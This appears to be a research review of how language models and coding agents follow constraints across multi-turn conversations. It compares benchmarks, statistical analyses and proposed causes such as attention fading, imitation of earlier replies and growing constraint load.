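In November 2026, Xu and colleagues reported that difficulty comes from the number of constraints and that conversation length has no detectable effect. Their benchmark, ComplexIF, varies the two independently. Its verifiable split, in which programs check the constraints, has 1,245 tasks, with 177 or 178 at each length from four to ten user turns. Each task has one to three constraints. The first is always in the opening message, and any others come between turns 2 and 7.

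ComplexIF gives all 14 tested models a fixed history, which GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, and scores only the final reply.

In one task, the user asks for a poem in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. Two turns later, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next. In the final turn, the user asks for a more elegant version without repeating either rule. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the older rule but broke the newer one by ending a sentence with "sea" and beginning the next with "Sea-light". Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both.

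Averaged over the 14 models, the results by number of constraints were:

| Constraints in the task | Tasks | Constraints met | Tasks with every constraint met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 573 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 457 | 40.1% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 215 | 37.6% | 12.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that adding constraints gives the model more chances to fail but doesn't make each constraint harder to meet. The right-hand column supports the first claim. The second is less certain, because the constraint satisfaction rate rises from one constraint to two, and it would be odd if a second constraint made the first one easier.

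A more likely reason is that tasks were discarded if a strong model couldn't solve them, which probably left easier constraints in the tasks with two or three and could hide a real increase in difficulty. Harada and colleagues and Vasileva didn't discard combinations because a model had failed them, and both found in single-prompt tests that the constraint satisfaction rate falls as the number of constraints rises.

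To test the effect of length, Xu and colleagues fitted a line relating the share of models that solved each task to its number of turns. The share rose by 0.53 percentage points per extra turn, with a standard error of 0.46. Between four and ten turns, the data are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 9, including no effect. Separate fits for tasks with one, two and three constraints showed no trend either.

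The age of a constraint, meaning the number of turns since the user stated it, made no consistent difference. Models met constraints from the opening message about as often as those from just before the final reply. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. The first constraint in every task is in turn 1, so its age equals the length of the conversation. Only the later constraints, which 672 tasks have, can show an effect of age separate from that of length.

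The benchmark's other half, the rubric split, covers requirements such as keeping a persona or writing for a particular audience. Its 1,471 tasks average 6.8 requirements each, and LLM judges decide most of them. Models met 90.6% of the requirements, more than twice the rate for the verifiable constraints, but they met every requirement in only 53.0% (Qwen3.5 4B) to 76.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the tasks.

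The number of requirements has a large effect here too. The average pass rate fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three requirements to 28.3% for tasks with 15 to 20, while the share of requirements met stayed between 84% and 93%. The published analysis of length and age covers only the verifiable split.

### Can both results be right?

Both results can be true, since the tests cover different conversation lengths. ComplexIF stops at ten turns, and Xu and colleagues say that much longer conversations may behave differently. If SEQUOR's 26-point fall with one constraint built up evenly, a conversation would lose only about 3 points between turns 4 and 10. ComplexIF's scores are also much lower to begin with. The average model solved about a quarter of the verifiable tasks, so the same proportional loss would be about one point, which ComplexIF's data can't rule out.

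Many of its tasks are also too hard to show a decline. In a further analysis of 1,168 verifiable tasks, all 14 models failed the same 421. A model that can't meet a constraint in a four-turn conversation can't do any worse in a ten-turn one. At first, models often follow SEQUOR's constraints, such as being snarky or avoiding pronouns, so any later decline is easier to see. A good compromise would be to test the effect of length on ComplexIF's rubric split, where models start at about 90%.

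Who wrote the earlier replies may matter as much as the length of the conversation. In SEQUOR, a model's own lapses stay in the transcript and may lead to more. In ComplexIF, strong models wrote the earlier replies, and in the poem example all of them follow the rules in force. A tested model can copy that pattern even if it would not have kept to the rules on its own. If a model's own mistakes cause most of the decay, ComplexIF would largely miss it. SEQUOR has no fixed-history version to compare with, so the size of this effect is unknown.

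The filter for solvable tasks could also hide an effect of length. A task entered the benchmark only if a strong model succeeded at the end of its conversation. If longer conversations made constraints harder to meet, more of the long tasks would have failed the filter, and those that remained would be easier than average. Xu and colleagues then selected almost equal numbers of tasks at each length, so the final set would not show these losses. Comparing the share of tasks that passed the filter at each length would help check for this effect without testing more models.

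Differences between the models probably explain less. ComplexIF includes stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while SEQUOR's are mostly smaller. But both tests include GPT-oss-120B, which lost 35.5 points in SEQUOR's Single regime. Its results by length in ComplexIF would show whether the same model can decline in one test but not the other, but Xu and colleagues report the effect of length only as an average over all 14 models.

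SEQUOR's result with one constraint is hard to explain unless replies get at least somewhat worse as a conversation gets longer, and nothing in ComplexIF contradicts it. ComplexIF is better evidence about ordinary short conversations. When a user states three demanding constraints in one of those, the number of constraints is a greater concern than how long ago the user stated them.

### Tests with newer models

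Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, also used only one constraint per conversation. The user sets it at the start, asks several related questions that don't mention it, and then makes a request that tests whether the model still follows it. A reply passes only if it answers the request and meets the constraint. The seven models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

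The average pass rate hardly changed, from 90.9% in turn 3 to 90.0% in turn 12, which is consistent with ComplexIF. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by much, from 64% to 54%, a difference of two or three replies out of the 25 tested per model at each depth. Its low scores here are surprising because it scored highest of all 14 models on ComplexIF's verifiable split.

The other six models also took a longer test, with 12 constraints on numbers, format or logical rules. They passed 94.4% of the time at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. The decline looks much smaller than the average in SEQUOR, but there were only 72 replies at each depth, so the difference between turns 12 and 50 is three replies. At turn 50, the models did worst on numerical constraints, which they met 79.2% of the time even though they could always state the constraint when asked.

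There are reasons besides the small samples to treat these figures with some caution. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, scores 98.4% overall but averages only 89% across the five types of constraint. Zhu and Yuan's results make a steep decline in these six models unlikely, but they are too imprecise to show whether there is a gentle one.

A different approach is to add turns that contain no new requirement. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, using 414 tasks in coding, mathematics, database queries and tool use. The user reveals each task over several turns. In one version, the user also sends two extra messages that clarify something already settled, without changing the correct answer. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

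The two extra messages lowered average accuracy from 55.43% to 51.00%. Most of the drop came from coding, where the average fell by 12 points, while the average for database queries didn't change. In coding, Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 88% to 58%, but GPT-5.6 Luna only dropped from 93% to 92%. Extra conversation can therefore lower accuracy even when it adds no requirements, but the effect depends heavily on the task and the model.

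Chen and colleagues scored whether the final answer was correct, so the 4.43-point loss isn't a rate of decay for constraints. A model can get a calculation wrong while meeting every requirement about the answer's form. The much larger loss in their study, 36.30 points, came from spreading the task over several turns instead of stating it in one message. That changes how the model receives the task, so the loss doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

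### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would independently vary the number of constraints, how long ago they were given, and the length of the conversation. Every condition would end with the same request, and programs would check the same constraints in the final reply. Four comparisons would be enough to measure the main effects.

| Effect | First condition | Second condition |
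|---|---|---|
| Length | One constraint, in the only message of a one-turn conversation | The same constraint, new in turn 50 |
| Age | One constraint, new in turn 50 | The same constraint, stated in turn 1 of 50 |
| Load | One constraint in a one-turn conversation | Three constraints in a one-turn conversation |
| Order of arrival | Three constraints, all stated in turn 1 of 50 | The same three, stated in turns 1, 11 and 21 |

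SEQUOR already approximates most of these conditions. The main exception is a conversation where the first constraint arrives late. Turn 41 of the Replace 10 regime is the closest match, but by then the user has cancelled four earlier constraints. A cleaner test would introduce the first constraint in turn 50, after 49 turns of ordinary questions.

The experiment should also report the constraint satisfaction rate in every condition, since full-turn success alone can't show whether each constraint gets harder to meet. SEQUOR's judge evaluates each constraint separately at every turn, so Canaverde and colleagues could calculate these rates from the replies they already have.

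Measuring the effect of a model's own mistakes would require three versions of each long conversation. In the first, the model continues from its own replies. In the second, it continues from a fixed history in which every earlier reply meets the constraint, and in the third, from a fixed history in which some replies miss it. If accuracy falls only when the history contains misses, the number of turns isn't the cause.

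The wording also has to stay the same. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) shows why in a study of systems that look up documents before answering. It compares an original question with a version reworded as a set of clues, first in one message and then over several turns. For some systems, much of the loss came from the rewording and appeared even when all the clues were in one message. A test of constraints should therefore use identical text whether a constraint appears in turn 1 or turn 50.

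Any filter for solvable tasks should test each set of constraints in a single turn, before the constraints go into a conversation. Each set that passes would then appear in every condition. This would remove impossible combinations without removing the long conversations that are hardest for models.

Such an experiment would need about 1,100 conversations per condition to detect a fall from 80% to 75% in one model, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. SEQUOR's 200 conversations per regime are enough to detect a fall of about 12 points from 80%. Using the same requests and constraints in every condition would reduce the number needed, since differences in difficulty between tasks would largely cancel out.

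## What goes wrong inside a long conversation?

Models rarely lose a fixed constraint altogether, since they can usually state one they have just broken when researchers ask. Why they broke it is less clear, and the evidence is better for some of the four main explanations than for others. Scores that fall from turn to turn can fit several explanations, so the strongest tests change one part of a conversation, such as the model's earlier replies, and check whether the next reply changes.

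| Proposed cause | Has an experiment changed the cause directly? |
|---|---|
| An early constraint loses influence as text accumulates | Partly, in a model from 2023 |
| The model follows its own earlier replies, including faulty ones | Yes, but mostly for correct answers, not for constraints |
| A replaced constraint still interferes | Only in tests of looking up values |
| The model retains the constraint but fails to apply it | No, researchers infer it by comparing what models state with what they do |

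### Does the constraint fade?

When a language model chooses the next token, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. As a conversation grows, that total is spread over more text, so an instruction at the start may lose influence.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in Llama 2 models. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To measure compliance at a given round, they replaced the incoming message with a test question and scored the answer with a program. Across 200 conversations, the 70B model gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow the other copy's.

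Li and colleagues then tracked attention in the smaller 7B model. The share of attention that went to the system prompt dropped sharply between turns but stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply. Simple dilution can't explain this, because the model's own words should dilute the prompt as much as the user's do. Using a simplified mathematical model, they show that text the language model generates stays close to the prompt in the space of internal representations, while a user's text can point in new directions. The published attention curves come from one attention head in 12 conversations, and they claim only that drift and falling attention occur together.

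Their most direct test was to raise the attention artificially. If the system prompt receives a share π of the attention, their method, split-softmax, changes it to

$$\pi' = \pi^{k}, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

and scales down the rest to match. With *k* at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The 70B model then followed its prompt more closely, though it lost some accuracy on a test of general knowledge. So attention to a prompt does affect how well the model follows it. Whether *falling* attention causes the decline is another matter. At a similar cost in accuracy, split-softmax did better than repeating the system prompt in the early rounds and worse in the later ones. A remedy for fading attention should have its advantage late in the conversation.

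*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) still uses the idea that persistent constraints fade. It distinguishes this fading from the related problems of irrelevant history surrounding useful information and earlier errors interfering with later replies. Its proposed system keeps global instructions in a separate prefix. If constraints faded steadily, older ones should be harder to follow, but Xu and colleagues found no consistent effect of a constraint's age over ten turns.

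### Models that can state the rule they break

A model that has lost a constraint shouldn't be able to repeat it. Zhu and Yuan tested for this loss by splitting each conversation into two branches. In one, the user makes the next request, and in the other, the user asks the model to state the constraint. The branches are separate, so the question can't remind the model of the constraint when it answers the request.

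In 88.6% of the failures, the model could state the constraint. The percentages imply that 79 of the 875 replies failed, including 47 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without that model, the share of failures in which the model could state the constraint is 84.4%, or about 27 of 32. A few of these failures may be unrelated to the constraint, since a reply also failed if it didn't properly answer the request.

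*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) found the same gap in a more open-ended task. Seven models developed research proposals from 38 briefs, each with a list of forbidden moves and five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget. Between versions, the user wrote only "Continue" in one condition and made requests like "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component" in another. After each of the first five turns, the model restated the brief in answer to a separate question, with 97.3% accuracy on average.

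The proposals still departed from the brief. In some pressured conversations, the model restated the constraints correctly but stretched or broke at least one. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of such conversations ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. The judge classed about nine in ten of these cases as stretching a constraint, for example with a plan that only arguably fits its budget. Human raters found outright violations in 7.7% of proposals written in one go and in 36.6% of those written under pressure.

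The neutral condition, in which the user only says "Continue", has six turns, as does the pressure condition. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence averaged 3.77 for proposals written in one go, 3.66 after neutral turns and 3.45 after pressure. The first drop may not be real, because a change of judge alone could lower the average by about 0.1. GPT-5.4, a stricter judge, scored Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals in the neutral condition, while Opus scored all the other proposals in these averages. The user's requests in the later turns mattered much more than the number of turns.

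Later requests can also make earlier constraints harder to meet. When a user asks the model to add a component to a proposal, the budget still applies, but the model lets the proposal exceed it. Users who keep asking for improvements may cause some of the decay in instruction-following.

Neither study shows that the model took the constraint into account while writing the failed reply. A question about the constraint directs the model to text that is still in its input, and Kruthof likewise describes the restatements as a test of whether the constraints are still legible, not of memory. A constraint could be easy to find when someone asks about it and still have too little influence on an ordinary reply, so the finding doesn't refute the attention account. But it does make it unlikely that most of these failures happened because the model could no longer find the constraint.

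A model can also follow a constraint and then drop it within a single reply. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) sorted 187 replies in which a model completed an added task correctly but broke a formatting constraint that it had met in a baseline test. In 55, the model followed the constraint for one task and dropped it when it moved to the other. In 51, it replaced the required format partway through, and in 44, it kept writing after the required ending. In another 19, it applied a constraint meant for the whole reply to only one section. In these 169 replies, the model acted on the constraint at some point, so it can't have missed it entirely.

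Small models with changing constraints are an exception. Varshney and Yadav ran 240 conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, in which the share of active constraints met fell from 88.7% in the first turn to 65.3% in the eighth. When a system prompt told the model to list the current constraints before each answer, the list was exactly right only 0.3% of the time. The model left out rules, invented others from the content of the task and never listed any as withdrawn. It also met fewer constraints than it did without this prompt. Getting the whole list exactly right is a demanding test, but a model that makes these errors has trouble keeping track of the constraints as well as applying them.

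### DRIFT-BENCH and the meaning of "forgetting"

Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, studied puzzles, for which a program can check exactly what went wrong. The benchmark, DRIFT-BENCH (unrelated to Kruthof's, which has almost the same name), has 816 test problems, split equally among scheduling, seating and logic grids. In a seating problem, for example, the user might put Karen in seat 3 and later say that Charlie can't sit next to Frank. Each problem lasts four to ten turns and adds one to three constraints per turn. The model has to give a complete arrangement each turn, which is correct only if it meets every constraint so far, so accuracy here is full-turn success.

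Each turn is checked by a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. Kawada also used the solver to check the problems when generating them, so every turn has a correct answer.

The test system keeps a ledger, a running list of the constraints it has extracted from the conversation. This allows Kawada to define two kinds of failure:

- **Contradiction:** the constraints in the ledger can't all hold at once.
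- **Drift:** the constraints in the ledger can all hold, but the answer violates at least one of them.

Four open-weight models tried each problem in four ways: answering directly, reasoning briefly first, answering with the ledger in the prompt, and using the ledger with a repair step. In the repair step, the system checks the answer and gives the model up to two more attempts if it finds a fault. For a contradiction, it sends the model a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a set of constraints that can't all hold but could if any one were removed. "Ann is on Tuesday", "Bob is on the same day as Ann" and "Bob is not on Tuesday" form such a set. For drift, the system reports only that the answer conflicts with the ledger, not which constraint it breaks.

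| Model | Best other method | With repair | Gain | Drift as a share of remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 1.8 points | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.4% | 38.2% | 6.8 points | 98.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.7% | 68.7% | 15.0 points | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.0% | 62.7% | 8.7 points | 99.9% |

Kawada concludes that after repair, models rarely contradict themselves but keep forgetting earlier commitments. The last column is less informative than it looks. Every problem has a solution, so a ledger that records the user's constraints accurately can never contain a contradiction. Contradictions were also rare before repair. Over 5,672 turns per model, counting retries, the system flagged a contradictory ledger once for Qwen3-8B, 212 times for Qwen3-32B, and two and four times for the gpt-oss models. The retries also removed nearly all malformed and incomplete answers,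 so almost the only error left is a complete answer that breaks a constraint, which the benchmark calls drift. Kawada reports this breakdown only for the repair method, so the error shares for the other three methods are unknown.

Calling these errors "forgetting" is an interpretation, and several of Kawada's results count against it. The models gave wrong answers even with the ledger in their context. After the system flagged an answer as conflicting with the ledger, Qwen3-8B reached a correct answer only 4.0% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 33.3% of the time. If forgetting were the problem, this reminder should have helped more.

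Accuracy depended heavily on the type of puzzle. With repair, gpt-oss-120b got 87.2% of scheduling turns right but 36.3% of seating turns, although scheduling problems end with slightly more constraints (12.8 on average, compared with 11.2). Seating is harder because moving one person can break a constraint on someone else, so a model with perfect memory would still have trouble finding a solution.

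One published transcript shows how varied the errors are. Qwen3-8B, answering directly, had to seat seven people at a round table. In turn 2, it put Charlie next to Frank just after the user had ruled that out. In turn 3, it put Frank in seat 8, which didn't exist. It didn't break an old constraint until turn 4, when it moved Karen out of the seat the user had given her in turn 1.

### How much of the fall is accumulation?

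With repair, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 93% at turn 1 to 40% at turn 10. The problems gain about 1.7 constraints per turn, so the model has roughly ten times as many to meet at turn 10. If it met each one as reliably as at the start, and misses were independent, the power rule would give

$$0.93^{10} \approx 48\%$$

Accumulation alone would therefore account for about 45 of the 53 points lost. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B, which started at 72%, predicts 4% at turn 10, and the model scored 6%.

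The remaining 8 points for gpt-oss-120b could easily be noise. Problems have between four and ten turns, so probably only about 120 of the 816 reach turn 10, which gives a margin of error of around 9 points. The estimate is also crude because constraints in these puzzles interact. Still, it suggests that forgetting explains little of the decline. A fixed risk of error for each new constraint produces a decline of about this size, although Kawada argues that the decline is too steep for that.

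Both of gpt-oss-120b's figures include the benefit of repair. At turn 10, it kept 43% of its turn-1 accuracy with repair and 30% when it answered directly.

### Lost in conversation

A model also reads its own earlier replies, which can mislead it. The best-known evidence comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving word problems, into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several turns. One maths problem starts by asking how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. The user says only in later turns how many snowballs he can make per hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

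All 15 models did worse when the user gave the information in pieces over several messages, with an average relative drop of 39%. When the user listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the information explains little of the drop.

Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times and split the result into two parts. Aptitude is the score a model reaches in its best runs, and unreliability is the distance between its best and worst runs:

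$$A = P_{90}(S) \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

Here $P_{90}(S)$ and $P_{10}(S)$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores. A model that scores 90 in good runs and 40 in bad ones has an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 50. Going from one message to several turns lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied much more from run to run.

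They identified four likely reasons for failure from the transcripts. Models answered before they had all the information, relied too much on their earlier wrong answers, gave too much weight to the first and last turns, and wrote long replies full of assumptions. These reasons are inferred from behaviors that tended to accompany failure. A smaller experiment on four of the tasks tests the role of the earlier conversation more directly.

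| How the user gives the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per turn, with all the earlier ones repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The second and fourth rows end with the same list of information, but in the fourth row a whole conversation comes before it, which lowers GPT-4o's score by 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 18. Reminders help, but they don't remove the effect of the earlier conversation.

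In the conversations behind the 39% figure, the user doesn't fully describe the task until the end, so a model that answers early has to guess. Like the losses that Chen and colleagues measured, the figure isn't a rate at which models stop following constraints. In an extra test, the user gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a document to translate two sentences at a time, and neither did clearly worse than when it got the whole document at once. A conversation in which the user sets a word limit and then asks unrelated questions is more like the translation test.

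### The replies of 2026

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that the effect persisted in newer models. GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% to 48.5% on four of the tasks, even with the pieces in a logical order. They propose a different cause, arguing that the model can do the task but misreads what the user means, for instance by taking a new piece of information as approval of its last answer.

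To test this, they had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, which raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6% to 73.9%. A memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier turns raised it only to 56.5%, which is good evidence against plain forgetting. The gain from rewriting is harder to interpret. Rewriting clarified what the user meant, but it also removed all the earlier replies, since the answering model saw only the new request, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The user's words also can't have been very ambiguous, given how well models did when Laban and colleagues listed them in one message.

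*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* finds a similar loss in question answering, both with and without document retrieval. It attributes part of the loss to rewording.

### What happens when someone edits the earlier replies?

If a model's own replies cause later failures, removing them should help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, removed the model's replies from the maths conversations of Laban and colleagues, and accuracy partly recovered. They also had GPT-5.2 write a new reply at each turn of 150 real chats, and a judge found that something from an earlier reply had wrongly carried over in 14.3% of turns. In one example, a user asks for code that plots data with one method and later switches to another, but the new code keeps a setting from the old method.

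The most common problem, in 39 of the 104 affected turns, was that the model kept the content or style of an earlier reply when the user had asked for something else. This is the problem closest to breaking a constraint. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the judge no longer found any of the three main problems in the turns it had flagged. That rules out length as the cause, but the perfect result is less surprising than it seems, because random Wikipedia passages don't contain the false claims or old code that the model could carry over.

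A larger experiment had more mixed results. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept the user's messages and replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Splitting up the information had lowered these models' scores by 0.186 on average, so removing their replies recovered about a seventh of the loss.

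The average effect is small because large gains and losses partly cancel. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that require calls to other software and lowered them by 0.133 on coding, where earlier drafts are presumably useful. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without its own replies. In a subset of 264 conversations, filler of the original length had almost the same effect as the single word (0.068 and 0.069), so the improvement didn't come from shortening the transcript.

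Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Replies near the end mattered no more than earlier ones. Some of the improvements are probably due to luck, since each conversation had about six chances to improve and only 43 of 60 selected effects were the same in all three runs.

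They then looked inside Qwen3-14B for a sign of which replies mattered. How much the model attended to a reply didn't distinguish harmful replies from those that made no difference. Harmful replies tended to change the model's internal state more at later points in the conversation, but no single measure worked across tasks. This evidence is more recent than the Llama 2 curves and suggests that attention alone doesn't reliably indicate what influences a model's answer. But it concerns earlier replies, so it tells us little about how much attention a user's constraint receives.

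Earlier replies therefore affect later ones. How much this contributes to the decay of constraints remains untested, because the replay experiments scored whether the final answer was right. Imitation of earlier mistakes could explain the low recovery rates in EvolIF, but so could constraints that are hard for the model.

### Old instructions that still have an effect

When a user replaces a constraint, the old version stays in the transcript. *Unable to Forget* and *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* studied a simple form of this problem, where a model must report a particular value after a series of updates. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), accuracy fell as the updates accumulated. The wrong answers were at first recently replaced values, then much older ones, and finally values that had never appeared. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models. In all of them, old information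 disrupted the recall of new information more than the reverse. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty.

These experiments vary the number of updates directly, so they are good evidence that old values interfere with lookup. But following a constraint is a different task from looking up a value, and users rarely change a word limit dozens of times. In SEQUOR, accuracy recovered each time the user replaced the constraint, which suggests that a few old versions do limited harm at first. In Varshney and Yadav's test, however, Llama 3.1 8B still acted on withdrawn constraints in 11% of the turns after the change. The test counted only constraints that a reply was unlikely to meet by chance. Coding agents also have more trouble with replaced constraints than with added ones.

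A model can keep using an earlier format even when the system prompt never allowed it. In *IHDec*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the user asks for something the system prompt rules out, such as a different closing sentence from the one it requires. The model should follow the system prompt. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to do so followed it in 26.8% of conflicts in single-turn conversations and only 12.6% in longer ones. It did worst when the user had contradicted the system prompt in both an earlier turn and the current one. Liu and colleagues attribute this largely to the model's tendency to continue the user's format once it has appeared in the conversation.

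The researchers measured the influence of each part of the conversation by removing it and calculating how much the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply changed. In single-turn conversations, when the trained model obeyed the system prompt, the system prompt usually had more influence than the user's text. In longer conversations, this was no longer the case, even when the model obeyed. Some of the user's influence is unavoidable, because removing the user's text also removes the request.

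The ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B fits this account less well. It followed the system prompt in 15.1% of single-turn conflicts and 31.2% of multi-turn ones. The multi-turn tests may be easier because they include conversations where only the earlier turn conflicts with the system prompt.

When a user's text influences the model more than the system prompt does, the IHDec method shifts the choice of the next token towards what the model would write without that text. This raised the ordinary model's score in multi-turn conflicts from 31.2% to 50.7%, so the competing text causes many of the failures. But the score rose even more in single-turn conflicts, which have no earlier turns to imitate, from 15.1% to 52.1%. The experiment is better evidence that a user's current request can override a standing instruction than that earlier turns make the problem worse.

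## How large is the gap when coding agents work through a project?

The gap can be much larger for coding agents than for chat models. In EvolIF's conversations, GPT-5's score for meeting single constraints was about 16 points higher than its score for meeting all of them in a turn. In MTAC-IFBench, a benchmark of multi-turn software projects by Wen and colleagues, the best of 11 models, GLM-5.2, met 80.4% of constraints but met all of them in 12.7% of turns. Much of the difference comes from the number of constraints, which averages 13 per turn.

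### What a coding agent has to follow

A coding agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness or scaffold, that lets it read and edit files, run commands and use other tools. Anthropic's Claude Code is one such harness. After a single message from the user, the agent may take dozens of steps within the same turn before it reports back.

The constraints in MTAC-IFBench cover the agent's work as well as its final message. They include rules about files (a project may have at most two levels of folders), tools (the agent should use its dedicated editing tools instead of general commands) and the order of work (the agent must write its plan to task_plan.md before every code change). An agent can break the planning rule and still produce correct code.

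The constraints also come from more places. Many projects have a policy file, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, with standing rules for any agent working there. In Harness-IF, Huang and colleagues also put rules in the system prompt, the descriptions of tools and reusable skills, and the user's messages. Each task contains 25 to 35 rules.

### A hundred projects

Wen and colleagues built MTAC-IFBench by having Gemini 3.1 Pro expand single requests for software into series of five to ten messages. The first message in each series asks for a bare skeleton, and later ones add or change features. Another model, Seed-2.0-Pro, then wrote up to eight constraints into each project's policy file and added or replaced up to two constraints in each user message. A constraint applies until the user replaces it, and the policy file never changes. Automatic checks and a review by 17 students reduced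 the 374 series to 100.

These constraints are probably harder than typical project rules, because Seed-2.0-Pro was prompted to choose ones that an agent would be likely to break if they weren't stated.

The projects average 7.04 turns and 91.33 constraints, or 12.97 per turn, counting a constraint once for every turn in which it applies. A seven-turn project can have at most 22 different constraints. Scripts check some constraints, and a judge agent, which can inspect the project and the record of the tested agent's steps, checks the rest. Their verdicts mostly match those of human raters. In the main test, every model worked in Claude Code and continued from its own files and replies.

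| Turns | Turns scored (approx.) | GLM-5.2: constraints met | GLM-5.2: fully correct turns | Claude Opus 4.6: constraints met | Claude Opus 4.6: fully correct turns | Gemini 3.1 Pro: constraints met | Gemini 3.1 Pro: fully correct turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 200 | 85.8% | 27.6% | 82.4% | 19.0% | 81.6% | 28.1% |
| 3–4 | 200 | 80.8% | 9.7% | 79.1% | 6.5% | 74.9% | 9.1% |
| 5–6 | 170 | 77.9% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 3.5% | 67.7% | 2.4% |
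| 7–8 | 90 | 78.0% | 5.8% | 76.4% | 3.3% | 61.7% | 0.0% |
| 9–10 | 43 | 76.1% | 2.6% | 76.2% | 2.3% | 58.2% | 0.0% |
| All | 704 | 80.4% | 12.7% | 78.6% | 8.7% | 71.0% | 11.1% |

The other eight models met between 60.6% and 76.5% of constraints and got between 1.1% and 8.9% of turns fully right.

The row for turns 9 and 10 is weak evidence. Judging by the published percentages, only about 43 turns were that late, so between 22 and 43 projects have a ninth turn. Opus's 2.3% and GLM-5.2's 2.6% each represent one fully correct turn. The late turns also come only from the longer projects, which may be harder throughout. The early fall is much better supported. Opus got about 61 turns fully right, 38 of them in the first two turns of a project.

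Gemini met fewer constraints than Opus overall but got more turns fully right, because its misses were concentrated in fewer turns. Its lead in fully correct turns came entirely from the first four turns. A developer choosing by average full-turn success would pick Gemini, the worse choice for a long project.

### How much of the fall comes from the growing load?

Wen and colleagues don't report how the load grows from turn to turn, but their design allows an estimate. If every policy file has the full eight constraints, an average load of 13 means each turn adds a net of about 1.2 constraints. The load would then be about 10 in the first two turns and 19 in turns 9 and 10.

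Under the power rule, that growth alone would cause a steep fall. If Opus had met 82.4% of constraints throughout, as it did in the first two turns, its predicted full-turn success would drop from about 14% with ten constraints to 2.5% with 19. Using its actual rate in the last two turns, 76.2%, lowers the prediction for 19 constraints to 0.6%. So most of the observed drop from 19.0% to 2.3% would probably have happened even if Opus had followed each constraint as reliably at the end as at the start.

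The changing load also helps explain why the averages don't fit the rule. With 13 constraints and an independent 78.6% chance of meeting each, 4.4% of turns would be fully correct, half the actual 8.7%. Applying the rule separately to each group of turns, with the estimated loads, raises the prediction to between 6% and 7%, because most of the successes come from early turns, which have fewer constraints. The remaining gap of about two points is probably due to misses falling in the same turns.

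The share of constraints met also fell, by 6 points for Opus and 23 for Gemini, which multiplication can't explain. Some of this drop may happen even if the agent forgets nothing, because a project keeps its files from earlier turns, while each chat reply is a new text. The scripts check the whole project, so a badly named function from turn 2 can fail the same check in every later turn until the agent fixes it. A rule about every file also gets harder to meet as the number of files grows.

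There is also evidence of a decline with only one rule. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tracked a deliberately trivial instruction in CLAUDE.md and found that compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code in a session. The length of the file, between 25 and 500 lines, made no detectable difference. Since the list of constraints didn't grow, the decline must have another cause, possibly the growing amount of code.

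### The same gap in other agent tests

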